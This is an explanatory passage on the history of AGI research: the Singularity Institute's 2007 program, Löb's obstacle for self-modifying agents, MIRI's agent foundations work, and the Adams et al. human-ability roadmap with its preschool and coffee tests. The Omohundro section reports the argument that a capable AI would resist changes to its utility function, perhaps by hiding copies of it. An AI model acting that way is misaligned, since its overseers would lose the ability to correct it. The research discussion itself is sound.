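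| 6. Evaluation | Write intelligence tests and ethics tests for AGI |
| 7. AGI design | Compare the strengths and weaknesses of existing designs |
| 8. Cognitive technologies | Develop efficient reasoning about uncertainty, and software that learns to write programs |

The tasks varied widely in difficulty. One was to translate Mizar, a library of mathematical proofs, into a format that other theorem-proving software could read, which the institute thought a qualified person could do in six months. Another was to define ethical behaviour mathematically. The institute called this a difficult research question in itself, and needed the definition before it could prove any theorem about an AI's ethics.

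The third area included coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI's highest goal should represent the collective desires of a group of people. He had explained it only informally, and the institute's researchers wanted a formal definition, partly because they were not sure that a group always has such a volition. If people's beliefs diverge too much, there may be no shared answer. The second area's plan for a shared vocabulary faces the same uncertainty, since Goertzel's questionnaire had already shown how easily a list of concepts favours its author's theory.

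The first area covered Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which the institute wanted to connect with practical tests. It also included two questions about self-modification that the researchers described as gaps in knowledge.

### Decisions about one's own code

The institute called the first gap reflective decision theory. Its researchers wrote that ordinary decision theory "tells us little" about software that regularly decides to radically change its own source code. They wanted to extend the theory to such systems because they saw no other way to understand formally how dangerous self-modifying AGIs could be and how people might keep them safe.

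In ordinary decision theory, an agent calculates the expected value of an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose keeping a program's present code has an expected value of 10. A rewrite would be worth 100 if the new version pursued the same goal, and −1,000 if it pursued a different one. The rewrite has the higher expected value as long as the chance of a changed goal is below about 8%.

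The arithmetic is easy, but decision theory doesn't provide a method for estimating that chance. It depends on what the new version will do in situations the old version has never analysed, and the rewrite is attractive because the new version can reason better. The new version will also judge later rewrites by its own standards, so a small flaw could affect every decision that follows, including whether to repair it.

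The second gap the institute identified concerned the conditions under which an AGI's "internal goal structure" would "remain invariant as the system self-modifies". Its researchers concluded that it would not be enough to make keeping its goals one of the system's top goals, though this was the obvious answer. Other conditions were necessary, and nobody had seriously investigated them.

Some people thought that a capable system would protect its goals anyway. Yudkowsky imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving software, gave a more detailed argument at the institute's 2007 conference, in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). He described a system with a utility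 function, a rule that assigns a value to each possible future. If someone changes the rule, the system will start acting in ways that score badly under the present rule. It therefore has a reason to resist the change, perhaps by making copies of the rule and locking them away.

He also argued that self-improvement would push any AI towards having such a rule. A traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever. A self-improving system would notice this waste and remove the inconsistency. Omohundro (2008) later concluded that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency.

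These arguments explain why a system would try to keep its goals, but they don't show that it would succeed. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a program about to replace its planning software may not know that the new software misinterprets its goal. Omohundro's argument raises another difficulty, because the traveller can remove the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences. A system that resolves conflicts among its goals has to make a similar choice, and its designers might not like the result.

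Small risks can also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. This compounding risk is why Yudkowsky and his colleagues became interested in mathematical proof.

### Why a program cannot vouch for its own proofs

A program that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal could rewrite itself any number of times without adding to the risk, if it could also prove that its replacement would meet the same standard. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the simplest version of this plan fails. They worked on the problem with other mathematicians at two workshops, and announced a draft paper in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that they repeat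 like tiles on a floor.

For example, a program called Old might look after a greenhouse. It opens a vent only if it can prove in a formal system T (a fixed set of axioms and rules) that doing so is safe for the plants. Old is evaluating whether to replace itself with New, which also requires a proof in T before opening a vent but finds proofs faster.

1. Old can't list everything New will do, since New will find proofs that Old has not found. It needs a general argument.
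2. By reading New's code, Old can prove that New will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that New's actions will be safe, Old also has to prove that whenever T proves an action safe, it really is safe.
4. Old can use only T to prove this.
5. According to Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S.
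6. If Old succeeded at step 3, T would therefore prove that *every* action is safe, including opening all the vents in a snowstorm. T would be useless as a guide, and contradictory if it also proved that some action is unsafe.

If T is reliable, Old cannot complete the proof, so its own rule forbids the replacement, even though New is just as careful.

Löb's theorem is surprising because "if I can prove it, it's true" looks harmless. Its proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the claim that opening the vents in a snowstorm is safe, and suppose T proves that if T proves S, then S is true. Using a technique from Kurt Gödel, a logician can write a sentence L in T that means "if T proves L, then S is true". The proof in T then runs as follows.

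1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S is true", since that is what L means.
2. T can check proofs, so it also proves that T proves L.
3. From these two results, T proves S.
4. By the assumption, if T proves S, then S is true. So if T proves L, S is true.
5. But this is exactly what L means, so T has now proved L.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give S, without any information about vents or snow.

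Old could get around the obstacle by giving New a weaker system. Mathematicians can build a series of systems in which each proves the reliability of the one before it. A program that uses the hundredth system can approve a replacement that uses the ninety-ninth, but the series runs out after 99 replacements. Each version can also prove less than its predecessor, even though the program is meant to be improving itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

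Another approach is to give the new program less freedom. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes approving one particular judgement from the much harder task of guaranteeing every judgement that another agent might ever make. If New only reasons, and Old keeps control of the vents, Old never has to guarantee all of New's judgements. A self-modifying system could similarly limit which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the part that approves actions cannot improve.

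The problem also affects theories outside AI. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers often describe knowledge and belief with logics that treat them much like provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of the standard ones become inconsistent when combined with self-referential sentences, and offers two alternatives that stay consistent.

### Tests in a virtual world

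The program also had well-posed parts. AGISim was a three-dimensional virtual world that programmers could download and change, though it still needed work. The institute wanted to create a shared set of learning tasks in it, such as playing tag, imitating an action and copying a structure made of blocks. In another planned challenge, an AI would watch a short film from the virtual world and answer simple questions in English about what happened. The researchers wanted several ways to compare systems and track progress, because no evaluation method was generally accepted. They did not expect any of these tasks to become the definitive intelligence test for AGI.

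The institute's researchers planned to test ethics in the same way, by placing an AGI among other agents and scoring how it treated them. They argued that this would be more rigorous than anything then available, although it could not guarantee that a system was safe. They wanted to start early so that ethics tests would become a normal part of AGI research.

These tests would have depended on answers to the foundational questions. To score an AGI's behaviour, someone has to decide what good behaviour is, a question in two of the other areas. A good score would also apply only to the version tested. If the system later rewrote itself, researchers would need to know whether its goals had survived before relying on the old result.

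The institute's other practical project concerned MOSES, software that Moshe Looks had developed for his doctorate in 2006. MOSES learns to write programs by a kind of selective breeding:

1. It generates many candidate programs and scores them on a task.
2. It keeps the best ones and builds a statistical model of what they have in common.
3. It uses the model to generate new candidates, and repeats the process.

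At the time, this worked only for fairly simple programs. A 2007 post on the institute's blog, quoted in the later forum discussion *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, announced a plan to apply MOSES to itself to improve how it learns. The institute also wanted to develop the mathematics of self-improving AI, and was raising money for two researchers, one for the practical work and one for the theory.

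The MOSES experiment could have shown whether repeated self-improvement speeds up or soon levels off, but it would have shown much less about goals. In such an experiment, the researchers choose the tasks and score the results, so the software can change how it learns but not what counts as success. An AGI with its own goals would be harder to study, because those goals would be part of the code it was changing.

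### Goertzel leaves and the practical work stops

The plan didn't last long. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, recalled that the only institute research he had ever directed was OpenCog, which the institute and his company Novamente had both funded at the start. OpenCog made some progress in this period, and Google funded eleven interns to work on it in the summer of 2008. But the institute lost interest after its executive director, Tyler Emerson, left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar took over. Goertzel gave up the title of research director in 2010 but stayed on as an adviser.

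By 2011 people on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started, were asking what had happened to the 2007 plan. In the discussion *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, a former visiting fellow replied that the practical projects had been Goertzel's and that the institute had dropped them when he left. The fellow had also heard that the institute's leaders now considered such experiments too unsafe. This is second-hand, but it fits Goertzel's account. He wrote that the institute was doing no practical AGI work because its researchers thought that building an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would probably kill everyone.

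The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. A few months later, it announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI, according to Timelines. The practical and theoretical work of the 2007 program had separated, and MIRI continued the theoretical work.

### The agent foundations agenda

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the new direction in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). People came to call it the agent foundations agenda, because it concerned the basic theory of agents rather than any particular AI system. Three of its topics continued the 2007 questions:

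- **Decision theory** asks what the best action is for an agent whose own decision procedure is part of the world it reasons about.
- **Logical uncertainty** asks how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it hasn't had time to prove or disprove.
- **Vingean reflection** asks how an agent can have good reasons to rely on a successor that is more intelligent than itself, when it can't predict exactly what that successor will do. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

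The best-known result came from work on logical uncertainty. If nobody has calculated a certain distant digit of π, it seems reasonable to give each possibility from 0 to 9 a probability of 10%. But the digit follows from the axioms of mathematics, so ordinary probability theory requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Nobody can assign those probabilities without doing the calculation.

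In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a solution called logical induction, which resembles a betting market. Every day, an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The algorithm chooses prices so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of a share in "this digit is 7" should therefore settle near 0.10 unless an efficient strategy can find a better pattern and profit from it.

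Logical induction also gives a reasoner a way to have some confidence in itself. The algorithm learns to assign a high probability to the statement that its own axioms won't produce a contradiction within a given number of steps, long before it could check all those steps. However, it is far too slow for practical use, so it is much better at showing what good reasoning under logical uncertainty looks like than how to build a system that reasons this way.

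Garrabrant and Abram Demski then gave a broader account of the problem in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). They observed that traditional theories treat an agent as separate from its environment. AIXI, for example, exchanges actions and observations with a world that does not contain it. A real AI runs on a computer that it could damage or improve, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world. Demski and Garrabrant surveyed the obstacles this creates but did not claim to have overcome them.

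MIRI changed its strategy several times after this. In 2018 it announced new lines of research and said it would keep most of the results private by default. Two years later it reported slow progress on them. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that MIRI would prioritize influencing policy and informing the public. The agent foundations researchers left during that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

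Work on the 2007 questions has continued on a smaller scale. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to the question of when agents keep their properties over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, because such agents don't need proof before they act. Armstrong did not show that these agents would keep their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Several of the results concern agents that use updateless decision theory, which means they follow the plan they would have chosen before they received their latest information.

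Using probabilities brings back the worry that small risks add up, though perhaps in a milder form. The 37% figure depends on each rewrite carrying a new, independent risk. If all the versions reason the same way, they probably make most of the same errors, so a thousand approvals may be little riskier than one.

### Can anyone study safety before building an AGI?

In the 2011 LessWrong debate, which also covered MOSES, critics of the institute compared its work to designing safe aeroplanes before anyone had built one that could fly. One participant in *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program* listed flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings, among the problems that engineers could hardly have predicted without experiments. Another warned that there are limits on how well any computer can reason with probabilities, and that researchers who ignore those limits could design something impossible.

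Defenders of the institute replied that everyone knows a safe aeroplane is one in which people don't die, but nobody had an equally clear idea of a Friendly AI, and people could work on defining it now. One defender also argued that AGI researchers would accept any design that worked, whereas safety required a very specific kind, so learning to build the wrong kind would not help much.

Another objection was that studying Friendliness before AGI was like studying computer chess before anyone knew how to build a computer. This comparison supports the institute's case, because John von Neumann published the theory behind the minimax strategy in 1928, before electronic computers existed, and chess programmers later relied on it for decades. But von Neumann knew the rules of chess and what counted as winning, while the 2007 program still needed a comparable definition of Friendliness.

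Goertzel criticised the institute's hopes for proof on similar grounds. A proof about the real world depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Human values are vague and keep changing, so proving that an AGI will always pursue an exact goal is of little use if people can't state the right goal exactly. He also suspected that any system with high intelligence and limited computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered closer to a provably safe AGI than anything the institute had made public, but it would have needed far too much computing power to build.

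He proposed instead that researchers build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot helpers, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. Theory would grow out of these experiments, and humanity could then decide whether to continue or pause.

Whether this plan is sensible depends largely on how suddenly AI might improve. If an early system could rapidly rewrite itself into something far more intelligent than people, they might have no chance to correct a mistake made in the first experiment. Goertzel thought this was possible but very unlikely before a system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He had no proof of this, and he complained that the institute had never published a clear argument for the opposite view. If he was right, there would be time to learn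 from mistakes. Even then, his plan would require people to stop when the evidence showed that they should, and he believed that people would not voluntarily halt the race to develop such technologies.

The Löb problem is a useful test of the institute's side. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a defender of the work conceded that the problem might be shallow, and that people able to build AI might solve it as a side effect of something else, but still valued having a precise difficulty on which researchers could tell whether their proofs worked. Stating the difficulty precisely was a real achievement, since the 2007 program had posed its question only in words. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could discover the obstacle without building an AGI because Löb's theorem holds for any sufficiently powerful formal system.

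The researchers had to guess what kind of AGI people would build. Their result applies to agents that act only on proofs, and they could not know from mathematics whether any future system would work that way. An experiment with an early AGI might have corrected a wrong guess, but it would not have shown why such an agent can't approve its own replacement, because a program that refused to rewrite itself would have seemed to have a bug.

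## The roadmap drawn from human abilities

The Singularity Institute's researchers asked about a kind of mind that nobody had seen. Other AGI researchers started from people, the only available example of human-level intelligence. They listed what people can do, worked out what a system would need in order to do the same, and looked for abilities that no program had.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) used this method to draw a roadmap for the whole field. Its twelve co-authors, including Goertzel, developed the roadmap from an October 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee and the discussions around it. They took their requirements from people who build cognitive architectures, so it helps to look at one such architecture first.

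### Soar and its missing abilities

Soar grew out of Newell's wish for a single program that could do many different tasks. It dates from the early 1980s, and John Laird has worked on it for 40 years. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains it with a small exercise. Imagine the word WOW. Turn it upside down. Now say when you last saw the sister of the person it names. A Soar agent does this as follows:

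1. Rules for understanding language look up each word in semantic memory, which holds facts, and recognise a command to imagine something.
2. The spatial-visual system, which handles images, fetches a picture of the word.
3. On the next command, it rotates the picture and recognises the word MOM.
4. The rules search semantic memory for the mother's sister.
5. They search episodic memory, a record of the agent's experiences, for the last time it saw her.

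These parts stay the same whatever the agent does, so people give Soar a different job by changing only its knowledge.

Its knowledge of how to do things consists of if-then rules. In each cycle, some rules propose actions and others compare the proposals. A fixed procedure then picks one action, and further rules carry it out. If the rules don't settle what to do, Soar reaches an impasse. Suppose a robot arm is building a tower of blocks:

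1. The rules propose moving either the red block or the blue one, and no rule prefers one to the other.
2. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace for settling the choice.
3. There the agent imagines each move, and finds that moving the red block would bury one it needs later.
4. It returns to the original problem with a preference for the blue block.
5. A learning process called chunking turns this reasoning into a new rule, so next time the agent chooses immediately.

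Soar agents have controlled more than 20 real robots. In the 1990s, TacAir-Soar and a related program flew every kind of US tactical air mission in military training simulations. A more recent agent, Rosie, has learned over 60 games and puzzles from a teacher who explains them in simple English.

In 1990 Newell published a list of things that a human-like mind has to do, and assessed Soar against it. Laird assessed Soar against the list again in 2022, leaving out the items that apply mainly to living things.

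| Ability | Newell, 1990 | Laird, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Behave flexibly as the environment changes | yes | yes |
| Pursue goals sensibly | yes | yes |
| Act in real time | yes | yes |
| Cope with a rich, detailed environment | yes | yes |
| Reason with symbols | yes | yes |
| Use language | no | partial |
| Learn from experience | yes | partial |
| Live independently in a social community | no | partial |
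| Be aware of itself | no | no |

Soar's mark for learning went down because Laird was stricter than Newell, not because its learning had worsened. Laird also rated Soar on six abilities from other sources, giving it "yes" for three, "partial" for emotion and for reasoning about its own reasoning, and "no" for common sense. In total, Soar has eight of the 15 abilities and parts of five more.

Laird wrote that an optimist would call this well past the halfway point, but that essential elements still seemed to be missing. One explanation he offered is that showing an ability in a few agents does not prove that it is broad enough for every task, so a harsher judge might change many of his marks to "partial". The other is that a Soar agent can't develop into a capable agent by itself from the architecture and some built-in knowledge. Even Rosie does not get far without close human guidance.

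This is awkward for the method because the gap that bothered Laird most was not a separate item on the long list of human abilities he had checked Soar against. Learning is on the list, and Soar learns in several ways, but these don't add up to an agent that can educate itself. This resembles Newell's old complaint about psychology.

Other researchers also looked for gaps. At AGI-08, Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier (2008), in *Cognitive Architectures*, surveyed existing designs for their usefulness in creating AGI. They thought these could provide blueprints for systems with a broad range of human-like abilities, but also criticised them and set out grand challenges. Thórisson and Helgason (2012), in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, called Soar one of the most mature architectures but wrote that, like most AI architectures, it had mostly ignored perception and action. Laird partly agrees,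 since Soar has no general way to learn new perceptual categories, such as what counts as a cup.

### How to test a system that has no particular task

In October 2008, Laird and Pat Langley brought a group of researchers to the University of Michigan to discuss how to tell whether such systems were improving. Three of them, Joscha Bach, Matthias Scheutz and Goertzel, later helped write the roadmap. *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2009) summarised the discussion.

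The roadmap puts breadth ahead of excellence. A human-level system that knows chess should be able to play it, teach it, comment on other people's games and invent variants, but it doesn't have to play perfectly. This rules out the usual way of ranking programs, by skill at a single task, because a ranking by chess strength would place Deep Blue far above a system that could do all four things fairly well.

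It is also hard to tell why a system does well, because its behaviour depends on its fixed architecture, the knowledge that people programmed in, and what it has learned since. TacAir-Soar has more than 8,000 rules, so its success on missions reflects its programmers' knowledge of flying as well as the design of Soar. The US Air Force Research Laboratory once compared four architectures on a few tasks in one domain. According to Laird and colleagues, one lesson was that controlling for the knowledge people supply beforehand is both important and difficult. They considered a proper experimental comparison of whole architectures infeasible at the time.

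The group suggested measuring what people have to put in as well as what the system achieves. For example, researchers could measure how much extra programming or training a system needs to reach a given standard on a new task. A related measure, taskability, is how well a system can understand and start a new task without help from a programmer who knows its internal workings. Few systems of the time could do this at all. The group deliberately did not propose particular tests, leaving that for later workshops.

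### From the world to a test

Adams and colleagues took the goal of their roadmap from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks that people do for pay. Nilsson wanted to reach this goal with systems that people could teach, instead of a special program for each job.

In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010), Laird and Wray described the kind of world a human-level agent has to live in and derived from it what the agent must have. Adams and colleagues started from this work and added abilities and tests, which gave a chain of four steps.

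| Step | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Characteristics of environments, tasks and agents (8) | Complex environment with richly structured objects; changes and new things; patterns at several time scales; other agents who affect the result; complex, varied and new tasks; complex but limited interaction; limited computing power; long, continuous existence |
| Requirements on the agent (12) | Take on new tasks without reprogramming; use symbols; use seven kinds of knowledge, including beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive; think briefly or at length; learn in many ways; learn gradually while acting |
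| Competency areas (14) | Perception, actuation, memory, attention, reasoning, planning, learning, communication, social interaction, emotion, motivation, modelling self and other, building and creation, quantitative skills |
| Scenarios (6 described) | Video games, preschool, reading, stories and scenes, school, making coffee |

One human ability that runs through the whole chain is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want.

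1. Other agents affect how well the system does, so it helps to predict what they will do.
2. People act on what they believe, which may differ from what the system sees. The system therefore needs beliefs that do not depend on its current perception, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.
3. Theory of mind appears on the list of abilities under "modelling self and other".
4. One place to test it is the virtual preschool, where people teach a character in a simulated classroom.
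5. In the test, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. Sam comes back, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

The right answer is the red box, but a program that keeps only one record of where things are will answer blue. Adams and colleagues listed the characteristics and the requirements separately, so the link between the first two steps above is a reconstruction.

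The method ends with a search for programs that can do this. Some Soar agents predict what another agent will do by combining what they would do themselves with what they have learned about the other. But Laird marked Soar "partial" on social life and "no" on self-awareness, so people who build a new agent cannot rely on either.

The list of abilities is the weakest step in the roadmap's reasoning. Laird and Wray derived their requirements from the characteristics, but Adams and colleagues called their own list an "intuitive approach" to inventing tasks, and thought psychology could not yet supply a complete one. They mainly wanted to stop researchers from choosing only the tasks that suited their test environment. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy offered a way to make such a list less arbitrary. They compared an existing set of tests for intelligent agents with the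 Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and suggested tests for the abilities the set had missed.

Laird and Wray had set two challenges: finding tasks that involve all the characteristics at once, and dealing with the possibility that a system meeting some of the requirements might be impossible to extend to the rest. Adams and colleagues took up only the first. Their roadmap left the second to individual research groups, even though it is more foundational. A team could spend years meeting requirements before discovering that its design would never meet the last few. Such a team might feel as Laird did about Soar, that something was missing.

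### Why the map has no route

A technology roadmap usually shows a single series of milestones from a known starting point to a desired result. Adams and colleagues initially had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed result, so they decided to map the landscape first and then mark places on it that researchers could reach by different routes.

The map has two axes, both from the psychology of child development. One shows Jean Piaget's four stages, in which an infant learns to perceive and move, a small child to form mental images and use language, an older child to reason about categories and numbers, and an adolescent to reason about hypothetical situations. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the role of other people. A child first thinks by talking aloud, then learns to do things with help that it could not yet do alone, and gradually adopts its culture's tools,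 such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence is at the far end of both axes.

The authors decided against putting the abilities in order because AGI researchers disagreed about the order. Those in developmental robotics and deep learning usually began with perception and movement, while those who worked with logic preferred to begin with language and inference. Any single order would have favoured one group when the authors wanted them all to cooperate. The authors doubted that a competition could ever cover the whole roadmap, because its organisers would also have to decide which tasks came first.

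Adams and colleagues reported several disagreements besides the familiar one over how to define general intelligence, without naming who held each view. Some people argued that general intelligence could develop only in a body as rich as a human one, but the roadmap allowed researchers to skip unsolved problems such as vision, or even to have a hidden person handle them. Some believed that a few simple principles underlie all human-level intelligence. The roadmap's authors left this open, but argued that even if it were true, the visible results would be complex enough to need many tests. They also left open the opposite view, that the mind is a "big switch statement", a collection of separate programs plus something that chooses among them.

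The map leaves out the order, but it is still not neutral, because its axes run from birth to adulthood. AI has since developed in a very different sequence. Language models now take professional exams, but there is still no report of a robot making coffee in a stranger's house under the rules set by Adams and colleagues, who thought most ten-year-olds could learn the job. The hoped-for variety did not last either. In a recent paper on robot architectures, Sridharan sees a rapid decline in the diversity of approaches to robotics problems. He lists requirements that overlap with the older ones, including limited resources and an open world where knowledge is incomplete.

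Adams and colleagues also suggested a rough way to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence. A system that did well on half of the competency areas in several scenarios would have made very substantial progress, and one that did well on 90% would have almost reached the goal. They acknowledged that this measure was imprecise. It also treats all areas as equally important. A system could succeed in 13 of the 14 areas, or 93%, and fail only at learning, so people would have to reprogram it for every new job.

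### Games, preschool and school

The paper mentions seven scenarios but describes six under separate headings, perhaps because the preschool has both a virtual and a robot version. Adams and colleagues left most of the scoring for later, so most scenarios have no exact standard for success. The closest recent systems still show which parts of each scenario have become easier.

In the video-game scenario, a system gets only the picture, the sound and the controls. It has to discover how each game works by playing, and the game's score serves as pleasure or pain. The games range from Pong, or simpler, to complex three-dimensional ones, and include some that the system's makers have never seen. The test measures the system's score and how long it took to learn.

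Dreamer and SIMA 2, the two programs from 2025 that bear on Goertzel's question about virtual worlds, each do part of this. Dreamer learns what to do from rewards but starts each new task from scratch. SIMA 2 applies what it has already learned to new tasks, but it follows a person's instructions instead of discovering the aim for itself. A person who buys a new game usually works out the aim and also uses what they learned from earlier games. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made up of unfamiliar games, comes closer to the scenario than either project.

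Learning speed matters too. Laird expected a Soar agent given general knowledge about two-dimensional games and a few simple instructions to learn Atari games orders of magnitude faster than deep reinforcement learning alone. The project had just begun when he wrote this in 2022.

The preschool scenario has a blocks table, a ball area, a circle of chairs for conversation and a place for acting. One example task is unusually well designed. The system learns to build a pyramid from imitation and rewards, and then learns to build a structure from imitation, rewards and spoken advice. If it learns faster with the advice, it has used what the teacher said. Comparing the system with itself avoids having to decide how good its building must be.

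Robots are now much better at the manual tasks such a preschool would involve. The roboticist Benjie Holson devised household challenges for humanoid robots that progressed from opening a door with a round doorknob to buttoning and hanging a dress shirt. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat his test within months. However, the preschool was meant to show that a system could develop, and a robot that has learned to button shirts may not be able to learn anything else from a teacher.

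Another problem is that the ball task resembles a famous test that psychologists give to young children. If a system has learned from huge amounts of text, that text probably includes many versions of the test. The system's correct answer about Sam might then come from theory of mind or from memory, a distinction the task's designers didn't have to worry about much in 2012.

The reading scenario requires no body. The system works through the school reading curriculum and takes the same tests as children. It starts by matching characters in the text of picture books with people in the drawings, and later has to judge an author's purpose and look for misinformation. Language models are the obvious candidates, since one that does well on professional exams would presumably pass most children's reading tests. But the tests and many of the books are public, so the test data counts as leaked under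 the strict rule in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. A language model also does not work through the curriculum as a child does, so it may complete the scenario without showing how a system could learn to read from a few hundred books.

In the story scenario, the system might watch a cartoon and retell it in words, or read a story and turn it into a film. Researchers would show children the same material and compare the results. SIMA 2 does a small part of this task when it connects an instruction with what is happening in a game. The roadmap notes that the scenario ignores the system's own needs and its interaction with the world, which some researchers considered essential to intelligence. It includes the scenario anyway because it could compare systems that have those things with systems that don't.

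In the school scenario, a character in a virtual classroom attends a real high school class through a large screen. Staff may handle its speech and vision without the students' knowledge. Researchers measure how much the system learns, how it solves problems, what its classmates think of it and whether its presence helps them learn. Exam scores reflect only the first of these, and only in part. In one example task, the system starts with the ideas of a number, a variable and a function, and has to learn the techniques in a textbook to solve its problems. A system that already knows algebra can solve them, but that doesn't show that it learned the techniques from the textbook.

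### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The coffee scenario is the most precise. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in a 2007 interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this task into the Wozniak test.

1. The robot starts at the front door and rings or knocks.
2. It explains itself to a householder who has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots.
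3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes the coffee as the householder likes it and serves it in another room.

The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It also has to notice if it has come to the wrong house. It needs some understanding of the equipment too, because a percolator, unlike a drip pot, doesn't work without its top.

A robot arm at the University of Edinburgh can do the middle part of the Wozniak test. According to the university's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025), Ruaridh Mon-Williams led the research, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The arm takes spoken instructions. The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* explains that it looks for a mug by working out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, then measures and mixes the coffee.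 This is real adaptation, since nobody programmed the arm for those drawers. But the arm does not enter the house on its own, and much of the test happens before and after the coffee is made.

Memo, a wheeled, two-armed robot from Sunday Robotics, has made espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, according to TechSpot, and was then approaching its first user trials. Other companies advertise robots that serve coffee to visitors. In the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, warns that most of the humanoid robots people see are either remote-controlled or follow very specific paths and chores. Neo, a home robot that 1X launched in October 2025, was one of those under remote control. According to WFTV, a Florida television station, the remaining difficulty is entering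 an unfamiliar home, remembering where things are and finishing the job after something has changed, which is very close to the original test.

A robot with better hands and legs might still struggle to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, because part of the difficulty seems to be knowing what to do. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post by a LessWrong user, describes a test in which a person tried the task by following instructions from the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without help. The user estimated that an experienced person would need about seven minutes, or 2.3 minutes per mistake. If such mistakes come at a constant rate, a robot with perfect hands controlled by this model would get through the seven minutes without one only about 5% of the time. This was a single attempt, and the user called the estimate very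 noisy.

Adams and colleagues thought the coffee test would be extremely hard to cheat on, because building a robot that can learn household jobs in general would be cheaper than programming every movement for every coffee maker. They may be wrong, because a company could train a robot on recordings of people making coffee in thousands of homes, and it might do very well at coffee and badly at laundry. Researchers could check by giving the successful robot a different chore in the next stranger's house, with no extra training.

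Adams and colleagues gave broader advice that would help with all the scenarios. They recommended a few dozen related tasks in an environment drawn from a broad class, such as any preschool rather than one the designers know in advance. This makes the test harder to prepare for but also harder to define, and they accepted that it is much less well specified than a chess contest.

### Are people the right template?

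Many researchers would object that a machine doesn't need to resemble a person. The competency list includes smell, taste, sympathy and musical communication, and it's not obvious that an AGI needs any of them. Goertzel rejected the label "human-level intelligence" in 2007 but co-authored a paper with "human-level" in its title in 2012. Wang distinguishes five senses of AI, and in his view a list of human abilities describes only one or two of them.

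Laird and colleagues wrote in 2009 that researchers could take inspiration from people as "a tactic instead of a necessity". A system should have the full range of human cognitive abilities, but it doesn't have to match human reaction times or make human mistakes. Adams and colleagues applied the same idea to the preschool. Because a robot's body is so different from a child's, they wanted the robot to think in broadly similar ways, not to imitate a child. Adams, the roadmap's first author, later argued with Banavar and Campbell in *I-athlon* (2016) that fooling a judge into believing a computer is human is a distraction from building human-level intelligence.

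Adams and colleagues also explained why a purely mathematical definition could not replace the human template. Human intelligence is much broader than a chess program, but it is less general than AIXI and is biased towards the kinds of environment in which people grow up. Until someone formally describes those environments, people are the best available evidence of the abilities they require. Adams and colleagues said that their lists were probably neither necessary nor sufficient, and offered them as a starting point.

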